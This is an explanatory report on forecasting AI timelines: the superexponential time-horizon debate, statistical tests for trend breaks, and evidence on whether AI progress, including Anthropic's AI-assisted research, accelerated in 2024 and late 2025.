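*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on capability, not the date. This is correct for the hyperbolic equation, where the growth rate is $cA^f$. If the horizon takes 4.5 months to double from 15 minutes, it takes about 16 years to double from 15 nanoseconds, and more than 160 years to go from 15 nanoseconds to infinity.

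However, the reply does not justify the 10%. titotal noted that the forecasters had treated this figure as certain although the result depended heavily on it. titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's time-horizon data. The curves matched the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months.

The forecasters agreed that many curves fit. Their case for superexponential growth rests on two other arguments:

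- An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, if task length means the time a person needs. To get there with finite effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow superexponentially.
- Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires planning and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over between long tasks, so later doublings should be easier.

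titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way, because AI developers have far fewer examples of them to train on. The first argument is stronger, but it concerns where the curve ends. The horizon could grow exponentially for years and then shoot up. METR (2026) accepts the argument for eventual superexponential growth while noting that there is little data on its shape. This matters a great deal, since plausible values for how much easier each doubling gets can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model.

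titotal was also right that the code implied implausible speed-ups in the past. In 2022 it had AI research running at about 0.6 times its normal speed, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. The forecasters traced this to a bug in how they interpolated the speed-up. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, research ran 3.1 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.9. Fixing the bug delayed the median date by about nine months. With other corrections, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

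The new AI Futures Model keeps the superexponential assumption, with each doubling requiring 8% less growth in the logarithm of effective compute than the one before. With median parameters, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model's superexponential case. About two years of this roughly five-year delay arise because AI speeds up research less before that milestone in the new model. The old model ignored diminishing returns by assuming that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double progress. Slower growth in compute and staff, a limit on experiment compute, and changes to other parameters each add roughly another year.

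Forecasts have since moved earlier in response to new evidence. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Estimating the speed-up from code output

Both models need to know how much AI already speeds up researchers. In July 2026 Kwa estimated this from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend a share $w$ of their time coding and code output rises by a factor $M$, a standard production function gives a speed-up of

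$$U=M^w=8^{0.5}=2.83.$$

This assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, that a line of code is as useful as before, and that AI does not help with anything else. The formula also assumes how easily extra code can substitute for other work, but Kwa found that $U$ stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of values for this. If code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code adds less, but researchers must also have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for other work. These two effects happen to nearly cancel when $M$ is near 7.4.

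The share of time spent coding matters much more. The speed-up is 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. Kwa kept the share at 50%, roughly the median answer from the people he asked.

The quality of the code is also uncertain. When Kwa assumed that AI helps more with low-stakes code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI code is also 1.8 times as long for the same function, the estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

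When AI speeds up researchers, research as a whole speeds up by less because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula that gives labour an exponent of 0.55, which converts a 2.83-fold speed-up in researchers into a 1.77-fold speed-up in research. This could explain why Anthropic reported in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

### Detecting a rising rate of acceleration

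*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes looking for superexponential growth directly in capability data. A "jolt" is the third derivative of capability with respect to time, or the rate at which acceleration changes. The method smooths the data, fits a curve, differentiates it three times and tests whether the result stays above zero.

A positive jolt does not distinguish superexponential growth from ordinary growth. The third derivative of the exponential $e^{kt}$ is $k^3e^{kt}$, which is always positive. A logistic curve has a positive jolt until it reaches 21% of its ceiling. Orban defines superexponential growth by a positive jolt, while acknowledging that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times.

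Orban also gives a scaled version that is more useful:

$$J_N=\frac{C'''\,C}{C'\,C''}$$

where $C$ is capability and each prime marks a derivative. This equals 1 for an exponential, is above 1 for a hyperbola and is below 1 for a curve such as $t^3$, so a forecaster could test whether it exceeds 1.

Either version needs very precise data. Suppose a measure grows by 10% between readings, from 100 to 110, 121 and 133.1. The third difference, which approximates the third derivative, is

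$$133.1-3(121)+3(110)-100=0.1.$$

If each reading has an independent error of 1%, the error in this result is about 5, which is fifty times the signal. Taking more readings and smoothing the data both reduce the error, but smoothing makes the result depend partly on how the forecaster does it.

Orban tested the method only on simulated series. It found 95% of the jolts with a 5% false-positive rate when noise was low, and 85% with a 15% rate when noise was high. For a real test, Orban wants benchmarks that cover at least five years with the same set of tasks, have finely graded scores and are not close to saturation. METR's time horizons cover enough years, but they are far too noisy. A forecaster would do better to test whether the slope of the logarithm is rising. This test needs only a second derivative and directly measures whether doubling times are shrinking.

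## Statistical tests for a change in trend

A forecaster who suspects that a trend has changed can fit one straight line to the whole series, then fit separate lines to the data before and after the suspected date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when nothing has changed, so the forecaster has to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

### Jumps in level and changes in slope

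A trend with a break at date $t_b$ has the equation

$$\log y = a+bt+D\,\big(c+d\,(t-t_b)\big)$$

where $D$ is 0 up to the break and 1 after it. The jump in level is $c$, and the change in slope is $d$.

A one-time jump and a change in growth rate affect a forecast very differently. If a new technique triples performance once and growth then continues at the old rate, the old trend line stays too low by a factor of 3. If the doubling time instead falls from 12 months to 6, the old line is too low by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two years and 32 after five. Soon after the break, a single model at three times the old trend could fit either case.

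### The Chow test for a known date

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. It uses the statistic

$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/k}{S_2/(n-2k)}$$

where $S_1$ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, $S_2$ is the sum around the two separate lines, $n$ is the number of data points and $k$ is the number of parameters per line, which is 2. The numerator is the improvement per extra parameter, and the denominator measures the remaining scatter. If nothing has changed, $F$ is usually close to 1.

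As an example, here are 12 invented readings, given as base-2 logarithms so that one unit is one doubling.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

Suppose that developers adopted a new training method after reading 6. A single line leaves squared errors of 2.176. Separate lines for readings 1 to 6 and 7 to 12 leave 0.579 and 0.491, or 1.070 in total, so

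$$F=\frac{(2.176-1.070)/2}{1.070/8}=4.13.$$

With 12 points, $F$ exceeds 4.46 in 5% of series that have no break. The result falls just short of that, so the test does not confirm a change at the usual 5% level, even though we built the series with one. The underlying growth rate rises from 1 to 1.4 doublings per reading between readings 6 and 7, and the fitted slopes, 1.03 and 1.39, are close to the true values. Twelve readings with this much scatter are too few to confirm a 40% rise in the growth rate.

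### Searching for the date

A forecaster who doesn't know when the break happened can test every possible date. Requiring at least three readings on each side of the break leaves seven candidate dates in the example.

| Last reading before the break | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The largest value, 4.7, exceeds 4.46, but that threshold is for a date chosen in advance. The largest of seven values is more likely to exceed it by chance than the value at a single preselected date, so a forecaster who reported only the date with the largest value would overstate the evidence for a break.

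In 1960, Richard Quandt suggested using the largest statistic. Andrews (1993) worked out how large it tends to be when there is no break, in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The corrected table in Andrews (2003) gives a 5% threshold of 10.78 for two parameters when the search leaves out a quarter of the data at each end, as ours does. The table uses $F$ multiplied by the number of parameters, so the threshold for $F$ is 5.39, and 4.7 is not significant.

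Forecasters more often leave out 15% of the series at each end, which raises the table's threshold to 11.72. When the break date is known and the series is long, the threshold is only 5.99. A forecaster who searched for the date but still used 5.99 would find a break in roughly a third of series that have none.

A forecaster can also search for a break date unintentionally. Someone who tests for a break at the release of the first reasoning models because the chart bends there has used the data to choose the date, even though the release date itself is a matter of record. The ordinary Chow threshold then no longer applies.

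Even the higher thresholds are too low for short series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-parameter model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27. Under Andrews's theory, a value that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Hansen then kept the explanatory variables, replaced the outcomes with random numbers that had the same scatter but no break, and repeated the search on many such series. About 11% of them gave a statistic at least as large, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

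This kind of simulation, called a bootstrap, is especially useful for trends because Andrews's theory assumes that the explanatory variables fluctuate around a stable average, whereas the date always increases. Hansen's bootstrap requires errors that are independent of one another. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) recommends a different bootstrap for series whose values depend strongly on earlier ones or whose scatter changes over time.

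The date of a break is often much less certain than it looks on a chart. For the US growth model, the best estimate was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval of three years, and another, designed for small breaks, gave an interval of 30 years.

### Several breaks

A series may have more than one break, but trying every combination is impractical. There are 157,000 ways to place three breaks in a series of 100 points, and 72 million ways to place five. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's program avoids this by fitting a line once to each possible segment, of which there are only 5,050. It then finds the best place for one break in the first 20 points, the first 21 and so on, and reuses those answers when it adds another break.

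The forecaster supplies the data, a minimum segment length and a maximum number of breaks. The program returns the break dates and a line for each segment. To choose the number of breaks, *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) recommends first testing for any number of breaks up to a limit, usually five, and then testing whether each additional break improves the fit enough. Starting with a test for a single break can miss a temporary change, such as when growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate. The paper also warns that finding breaks one at a time, which works for changes in an average, can give the wrong dates for changes in a linear trend.

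**Segmented regression** usually requires the lines to meet, so the slope can change but the level cannot jump. The forecaster supplies the data and the largest number of kinks to consider, and the program returns their dates and the slopes between them. Because every extra kink improves the fit, the program needs a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

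$$\text{BIC}=n\ln\frac{S}{n}+p\ln n$$

Here $S$ is the sum of squared errors and $p$ is the number of parameters. The forecaster chooses the model with the lowest BIC. A kink adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. With 12 points, it lowers the BIC if it reduces the squared errors by more than 34%. In the example, a kink between readings 6 and 7 reduces them by 50%, so choosing by BIC correctly identifies a break that the tests did not confirm. This lower threshold also produces more false breaks. Casini and Perron report that, in simulations, sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than such criteria.

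**Bayesian change-point detection** gives the probability of a break at each date. The forecaster supplies the data, a prior probability for a break at each date, and priors for the slopes, levels and noise. For each date, the program calculates how probable the data would be if the break had happened then, averaged over the lines the priors allow, and combines this with the date's prior probability. Some versions update the probabilities with every new reading.

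If the example has exactly one break, with all seven dates equally likely beforehand and vague priors for the lines, the probability that the break came immediately after reading 7 is 22%. It is about 16% for each of the dates after readings 3, 5 and 6, and at least 8% for the others. The data therefore give little information about when the change happened. To calculate the probability that there was a break at all, the forecaster would also need a prior for its size, and in a short series that choice can determine the answer.

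### What goes wrong with AI data

All these methods work best with many independent, evenly spaced measurements, which AI capability series rarely have. A search that leaves out 15% of the data at each end can't place a break in the last five months of three years of evenly spaced data, which is when a forecaster would most want to find one. Hansen describes a test for that period that compares the latest few errors with every earlier run of errors of the same length. This test still needs enough earlier data to establish what errors are normal.

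Errors are also correlated. Models released around the same time share techniques, and one developer's models often build on each other, so several in a row may be above the trend for the same reason. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 30 readings give about as much information about an average as 10 independent ones. A forecaster who treats them as 30 independent readings will find too many breaks. In the extreme case, errors accumulate and the series never returns to the line, so its slope can seem to have changed when it hasn't. Casini and Perron describe tests, including one by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu, that remain valid whether errors fade or accumulate.

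A frontier series can jump when more models are released, even if the typical model is improving no faster, because the best of many models tends to be further above average than the best of a few. If models are normally distributed around a steady trend, increasing the number of releases per quarter from 5 to 20 raises the best one from an average of 1.16 standard deviations above the trend to 1.87.

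Release dates also bunch together, which gives busy periods more weight in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares each series in four ways to address this. One version is a frontier series, and another keeps the main numbered releases of three companies. The other two give every day a value, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line between records. Daily values stop a busy month from dominating the fit, but they do not add information. A forecaster who turned 20 records into 1,000 daily values and used $n=1{,}000$ in the Chow formula would find a break in almost any series.

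A smooth curve can also look like a kink. Take a series with no noise in which growth speeds up gradually:

$$\log_2 y=t+0.05t^2$$

We can measure the series at times 0 to 9 and fit one line to the first five points and another to the last five. The slopes are 1.2 and 1.7 doublings per period, and the $F$ statistic is 54, while the 5% threshold is 5.1 when the break date is known in advance. The test correctly and strongly rejects a single straight line, but growth did not change abruptly between times 4 and 5. A forecaster who concludes that growth switched to a new constant rate and extends the second line to time 14 will underestimate the value there by a factor of five.

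Without noise, the pattern of errors around each line would reveal the curve. Random scatter of 15% would hide this pattern, but $F$ would still be about 13. A better check is to fit smooth curves too and compare how well the lines and curves predict later data. Epoch AI does this with eight shapes, including quadratic and hyperbolic curves.

### How quickly could a test detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, used simulated data to find out how soon they could detect an acceleration. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models spanning ten years. Until the start of 2027, capability rose at the rate they had measured in real models, and after that it rose twice as fast. They tested each model on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks and estimated its capability from the scores. They then fitted two line segments to the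 frontier models, estimating the break date from the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a set threshold.

With moderate noise, detecting a twofold acceleration took two to three months from when it began, provided that all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, fourfold and eightfold accelerations were detected only slightly sooner than twofold ones.

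The method was fast partly because it raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period). If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, a positive result raises that chance only to 23%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that formal sequential tests could do better.

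A forecaster who repeats a test every month should also expect the result to change. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* found that conclusions about breaks in Canadian productivity varied considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised old figures and new data arrived. AI series have the same problem, because evaluators revise their tasks and re-estimate the results of old models.

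### Placebo dates

To guard against false alarms, researchers can run the same test on dates when nothing notable happened. If an AI milestone caused a break, the evidence for a break should be stronger at its date than at these placebo dates.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tested each month of 2022 for a break in trend. Their data were monthly counts of published US patent documents on AI and an index of Google searches for 20 AI-related terms. For each month, they fitted one model to the surrounding 24 months and separate models to the two halves, then scored how much the split improved predictions. Four of the months contained milestones, namely the releases of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion (both image generators), the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos.

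February, a placebo month, had the highest score, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. The milestones' average score of −2.09 was close to the placebos' −2.26. Most scores were negative, meaning that splitting the data made predictions worse. Rafe and Das write that no milestone was in the top three, although DALL-E 2 is second in their table. Second place would not be remarkable, because even if the months were ranked at random, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the four milestones would be in the top two.

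This result shows the risk of testing only the date of a famous release, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed nothing. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so few applications inspired by ChatGPT could have appeared in the 12 months the test covered. With only 12 candidates, even ranking first would happen by chance one time in 12, which is not significant at the 5% level. The test also measured patenting and public attention, not what AI systems could do.

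### Forecasting after a break

Once a forecaster accepts that a trend has changed, the simplest approach is to discard the data from before the break. This removes the bias from the old trend, but a line fitted to a few recent points is very uncertain. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that including some older data can reduce the average squared forecast error, because the gain in precision can outweigh the bias.

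Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give a formula for a simple case, in which the forecaster predicts the next period's growth from the average of recent growth rates. If $n$ periods have passed since the break and the forecaster averages the last $N$, where $N$ is at least $n$, the expected squared error is

$$1+\lambda^2\left(\frac{N-n}{N}\right)^2+\frac{1}{N}$$

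in units of the variance of growth from period to period. The 1 is unavoidable future noise, the middle term is the squared bias from old data, and $1/N$ is the uncertainty of the average. The size of the break, $\lambda$, is the change in average growth divided by its standard deviation. The table gives the error four periods after a break.

| Periods averaged | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
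| Small break ($\lambda=0.5$) | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Larger break ($\lambda=1$) | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.69 | 1.84 |

After the small break, using only the four new periods is worse than using all 40. After the larger break, adding old data soon makes the forecast worse. Old data are most useful when the break is small or recent, or when the series was less noisy before it. The choice of how much old data to use matters more for long forecasts. For total growth over 12 periods, the noise term is 12 times as large, but the other two terms are 144 times as large because an error in the growth rate repeats every period.

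But the forecaster rarely knows $\lambda$ or the date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest trying windows of different lengths and choosing the one that best predicted the most recent observations, or averaging the forecasts from several windows. Pesaran and Pick calculated the effect of averaging for a series of 100 observations. Compared with weighting all the data equally, averaging increased the squared error by about 1% of the noise variance when there was no break and reduced it by 19% to 40% when $\lambda$ was 1. In their simulations, averaging also predicted better than estimating the break date and using only later data when $\lambda$ was no more than 0.75, but worse when $\lambda$ was 1.

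Forecasters can also give older data less weight. If each observation counts 90% as much as the next one, its weight halves about every six and a half periods. The results depend heavily on that percentage. In *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) instead give each segment between breaks its own weight, which reduced forecast errors in their simulations. Hansen is less convinced that such refinements are worthwhile and recommends splitting the data at the estimated break, because this simple rule seems to work about as well as any other.

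A forecaster can also average the forecasts from different possible break dates, weighting each by the probability of its date. In the 12-reading example, the lines fitted after the seven candidate dates give forecasts of 21.0 to 22.3 doublings for reading 18, with a weighted average of 21.5. The trend we used to build the series reaches 21.9, while a single line through all the data gives 20.2, which is 1.7 doublings too low, or a factor of more than three. Averaging therefore gave a much better forecast than ignoring the possible break, even though the test result was not significant. In a series without a break, averaging would have added noise to the forecast.

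The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued that unexpected shifts in level are a main cause of large forecast failures. One of the remedies they studied, intercept correction, moves the forecast line up or down so that it passes through the latest observation. This removes the effect of a jump immediately, without an estimate of its date or size, but it also carries the latest observation's random error into the forecast. When the line's slope is accurate, the correction doubles the expected squared error if there was no jump, and reduces it only if the jump was larger than the typical scatter. It does not correct a wrong slope.

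## Whether AI progress has changed pace

Researchers have proposed two breaks in recent AI capability data. One falls in 2024, around the release of the first reasoning models, and appears in several series. The other falls in late 2025, and most of the evidence for it comes from one company, Anthropic.

### The 2024 break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in April 2024, after which the best score grew 90% faster. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

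In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for the break more thoroughly, using four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code. It fitted eight curves to each series. One was a straight line, another allowed a kink, and a third gave reasoning models and older models separate lines. The other five were smooth curves that could bend upwards.

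Epoch AI used an expanding window to test how well each curve predicted later scores. It fitted the curves to the data up to a starting date, which was June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far later scores fell from the predictions. It then repeated this, adding one observation to the fitted data each time. The main measure was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance. Because the curves were scored on data they had not been fitted to, a flexible curve gained no advantage from fitting noise.

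Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and older models worked best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves also did well on individual series, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Using separate lines also relied on hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were about to arrive and would need their own line. The result is therefore better evidence that the pace changed than that anyone could have predicted the change.

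Epoch AI has since published updated ECI lines, which can be used to separate the jump from the change in slope. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for older models was at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18 points above where the old line would have been. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope for the rest, so a one-off improvement alone cannot explain the 2024 break.

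The jump may also explain why Epoch AI's earlier estimate put the break five months before the first reasoning model. If that fit required its two segments to meet, the steeper segment had to start early to make up for the jump. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the older line in February 2024.

Scores on the WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for a break could easily have missed one.

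The three series that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers. Their agreement is good evidence that models began improving faster at this kind of work. It is much weaker evidence about other work, because all three would also have sped up if developers had concentrated on checkable tasks.

### Candidate causes of the 2024 break

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but other changes came within the same few months. Epoch AI notes that developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation while answering.

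*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits METR's series with separate line segments and asks what could have caused the bend. One commenter favours an explanation based on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which spread after researchers published a training algorithm called GRPO in 2024. The commenter also suggests cleaner training data as a possible cause, but rejects training on human ratings of answers because it mainly makes models obedient and inoffensive. They argue that the break could be as late as mid-2024.

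If the estimated date of a change in pace can move by several months, it does little to distinguish between possible causes that arrived months apart. A better test would compare models that each had only one of these causes, but outsiders rarely know enough about how companies trained their models to do this.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

The argument for a second break began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Anthropic measures its models on AECI, its own version of the ECI. It fitted a line to eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line.

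Anthropic expressed the acceleration as a slope ratio, the slope after a chosen breakpoint divided by the slope before it. Because only one model is far above the line, this ratio depends heavily on the breakpoint. The table shows the ratio we get by drawing a new line from a breakpoint on the old line straight to Mythos Preview.

| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
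|---|---|---|---|---|
| New slope (points a year) | 48 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| Slope ratio | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The same score is therefore consistent with progress becoming 40% faster or more than three times as fast. It is also consistent with no lasting acceleration, if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. The model may have belonged to a larger and more expensive class than the Opus models, in which case some of its lead came from size.

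Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, scored only about 1 point above the old line, within the usual scatter. This suggests that the Opus class was still improving at its earlier rate. However, it is little evidence of whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, because Opus 4.7 came out too soon to benefit much from any speedup.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic then gave METR access to data that could help settle the question. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also had scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models,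 whose training ended between July and October 2026.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

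The unreleased models affect this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no change in slope, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

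dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test this. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old slope did not fit, which supports Zvi's point. But a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased entries had the same dates as public models and scored within two points of them, and suspected that they were versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent measurements than it seems to.

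METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That removes one of the main alternative explanations, although Anthropic could still have changed how it divided its compute between different kinds of training. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

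The 80% is a guess, and the public evidence for it is thin. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because making researchers faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Kwa's formula for converting faster researchers into faster research would turn a factor of 12 into about 3.9, which is still above the highest rate METR considered likely.

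Outsiders cannot check most of the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

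METR had some independence from Anthropic. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and it was willing to contradict the company publicly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR's independence makes it less likely that it was repeating Anthropic's preferred account, but does not replace the missing data.

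### Whether other developers sped up too

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

We made a similar comparison with Epoch AI's public scores by fitting straight lines to record-setting models before and after October 2025. The table gives the slopes in ECI points a year. The first row covers reasoning models from any developer since September 2024, and the others cover Anthropic's models since Claude 3 Opus in early 2024.

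| Models | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records among all developers | 12.7 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Records among Anthropic's models | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| The same, without Claude Fable 5 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |

The first ratio matches METR's figure for all developers, but chance could easily have produced it. A Chow test on those 13 models gives a statistic of 1.8, below the 4.3 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The data run only to August 2026, and no model released between mid-June and mid-August beat Fable 5.

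The acceleration among Anthropic's public models depends almost entirely on Fable 5. Without it, the four remaining models after October 2025 improved at nearly the old rate, as one would expect after a single jump. METR's conclusion therefore relies heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation for Anthropic's break. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such break until late 2025. If each company sped up once, by a similar factor, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak.

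This explanation fits METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster, because a company can move compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation requires a long delay before the main benefit arrived. Anthropic's models were also improving by about 13 points a year before the break, compared with 6 for the older non-reasoning frontier. Some of this faster improvement was probably catching up, since Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, well below the original GPT-4's 126.2.

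nostalgebraist's comparison raises a problem for any frontier series. If a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one, the frontier bends upwards even though neither developer has changed pace. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Fitting each developer separately avoids this problem, but leaves fewer models per line.

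Google DeepMind has reported no comparable change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

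Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that report, at least until the summer. Google's best model scored 153.1 in November 2025 and 157.1 in August 2026, a rise of 5.5 points a year. The comparison probably understates Google's progress, because the August model came from its lighter Flash line.

The News International reported, however, that in an interview published on 29 November, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a large share of progress without raising the total rate if other sources of progress have become harder to find. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. Neither statement came with data that would let outsiders decide.

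### TasteVal's two trends

TasteVal, the benchmark whose results Jaffe and Sherburn used in the AI Futures Model, provides the strongest statistical evidence for a break in late 2025, but only on one of its two measures. It tests how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. The model proposes experiments for eight machine-learning tasks, and the same separate AI always writes and runs the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

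The performance multiplier compares final scores. A very simple solution counts as 0 and the expert's result as 1, so a model that scores halfway between them has a multiplier of 0.5. The compute multiplier compares how long the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested each measure for a break without fixing the date in advance. They found a break in the compute multiplier on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3 months after it (1.7 to 5). According to the bootstrap, a result this strong would occur less than 0.1% of the time if there were no break. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break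 ($p=0.12$).

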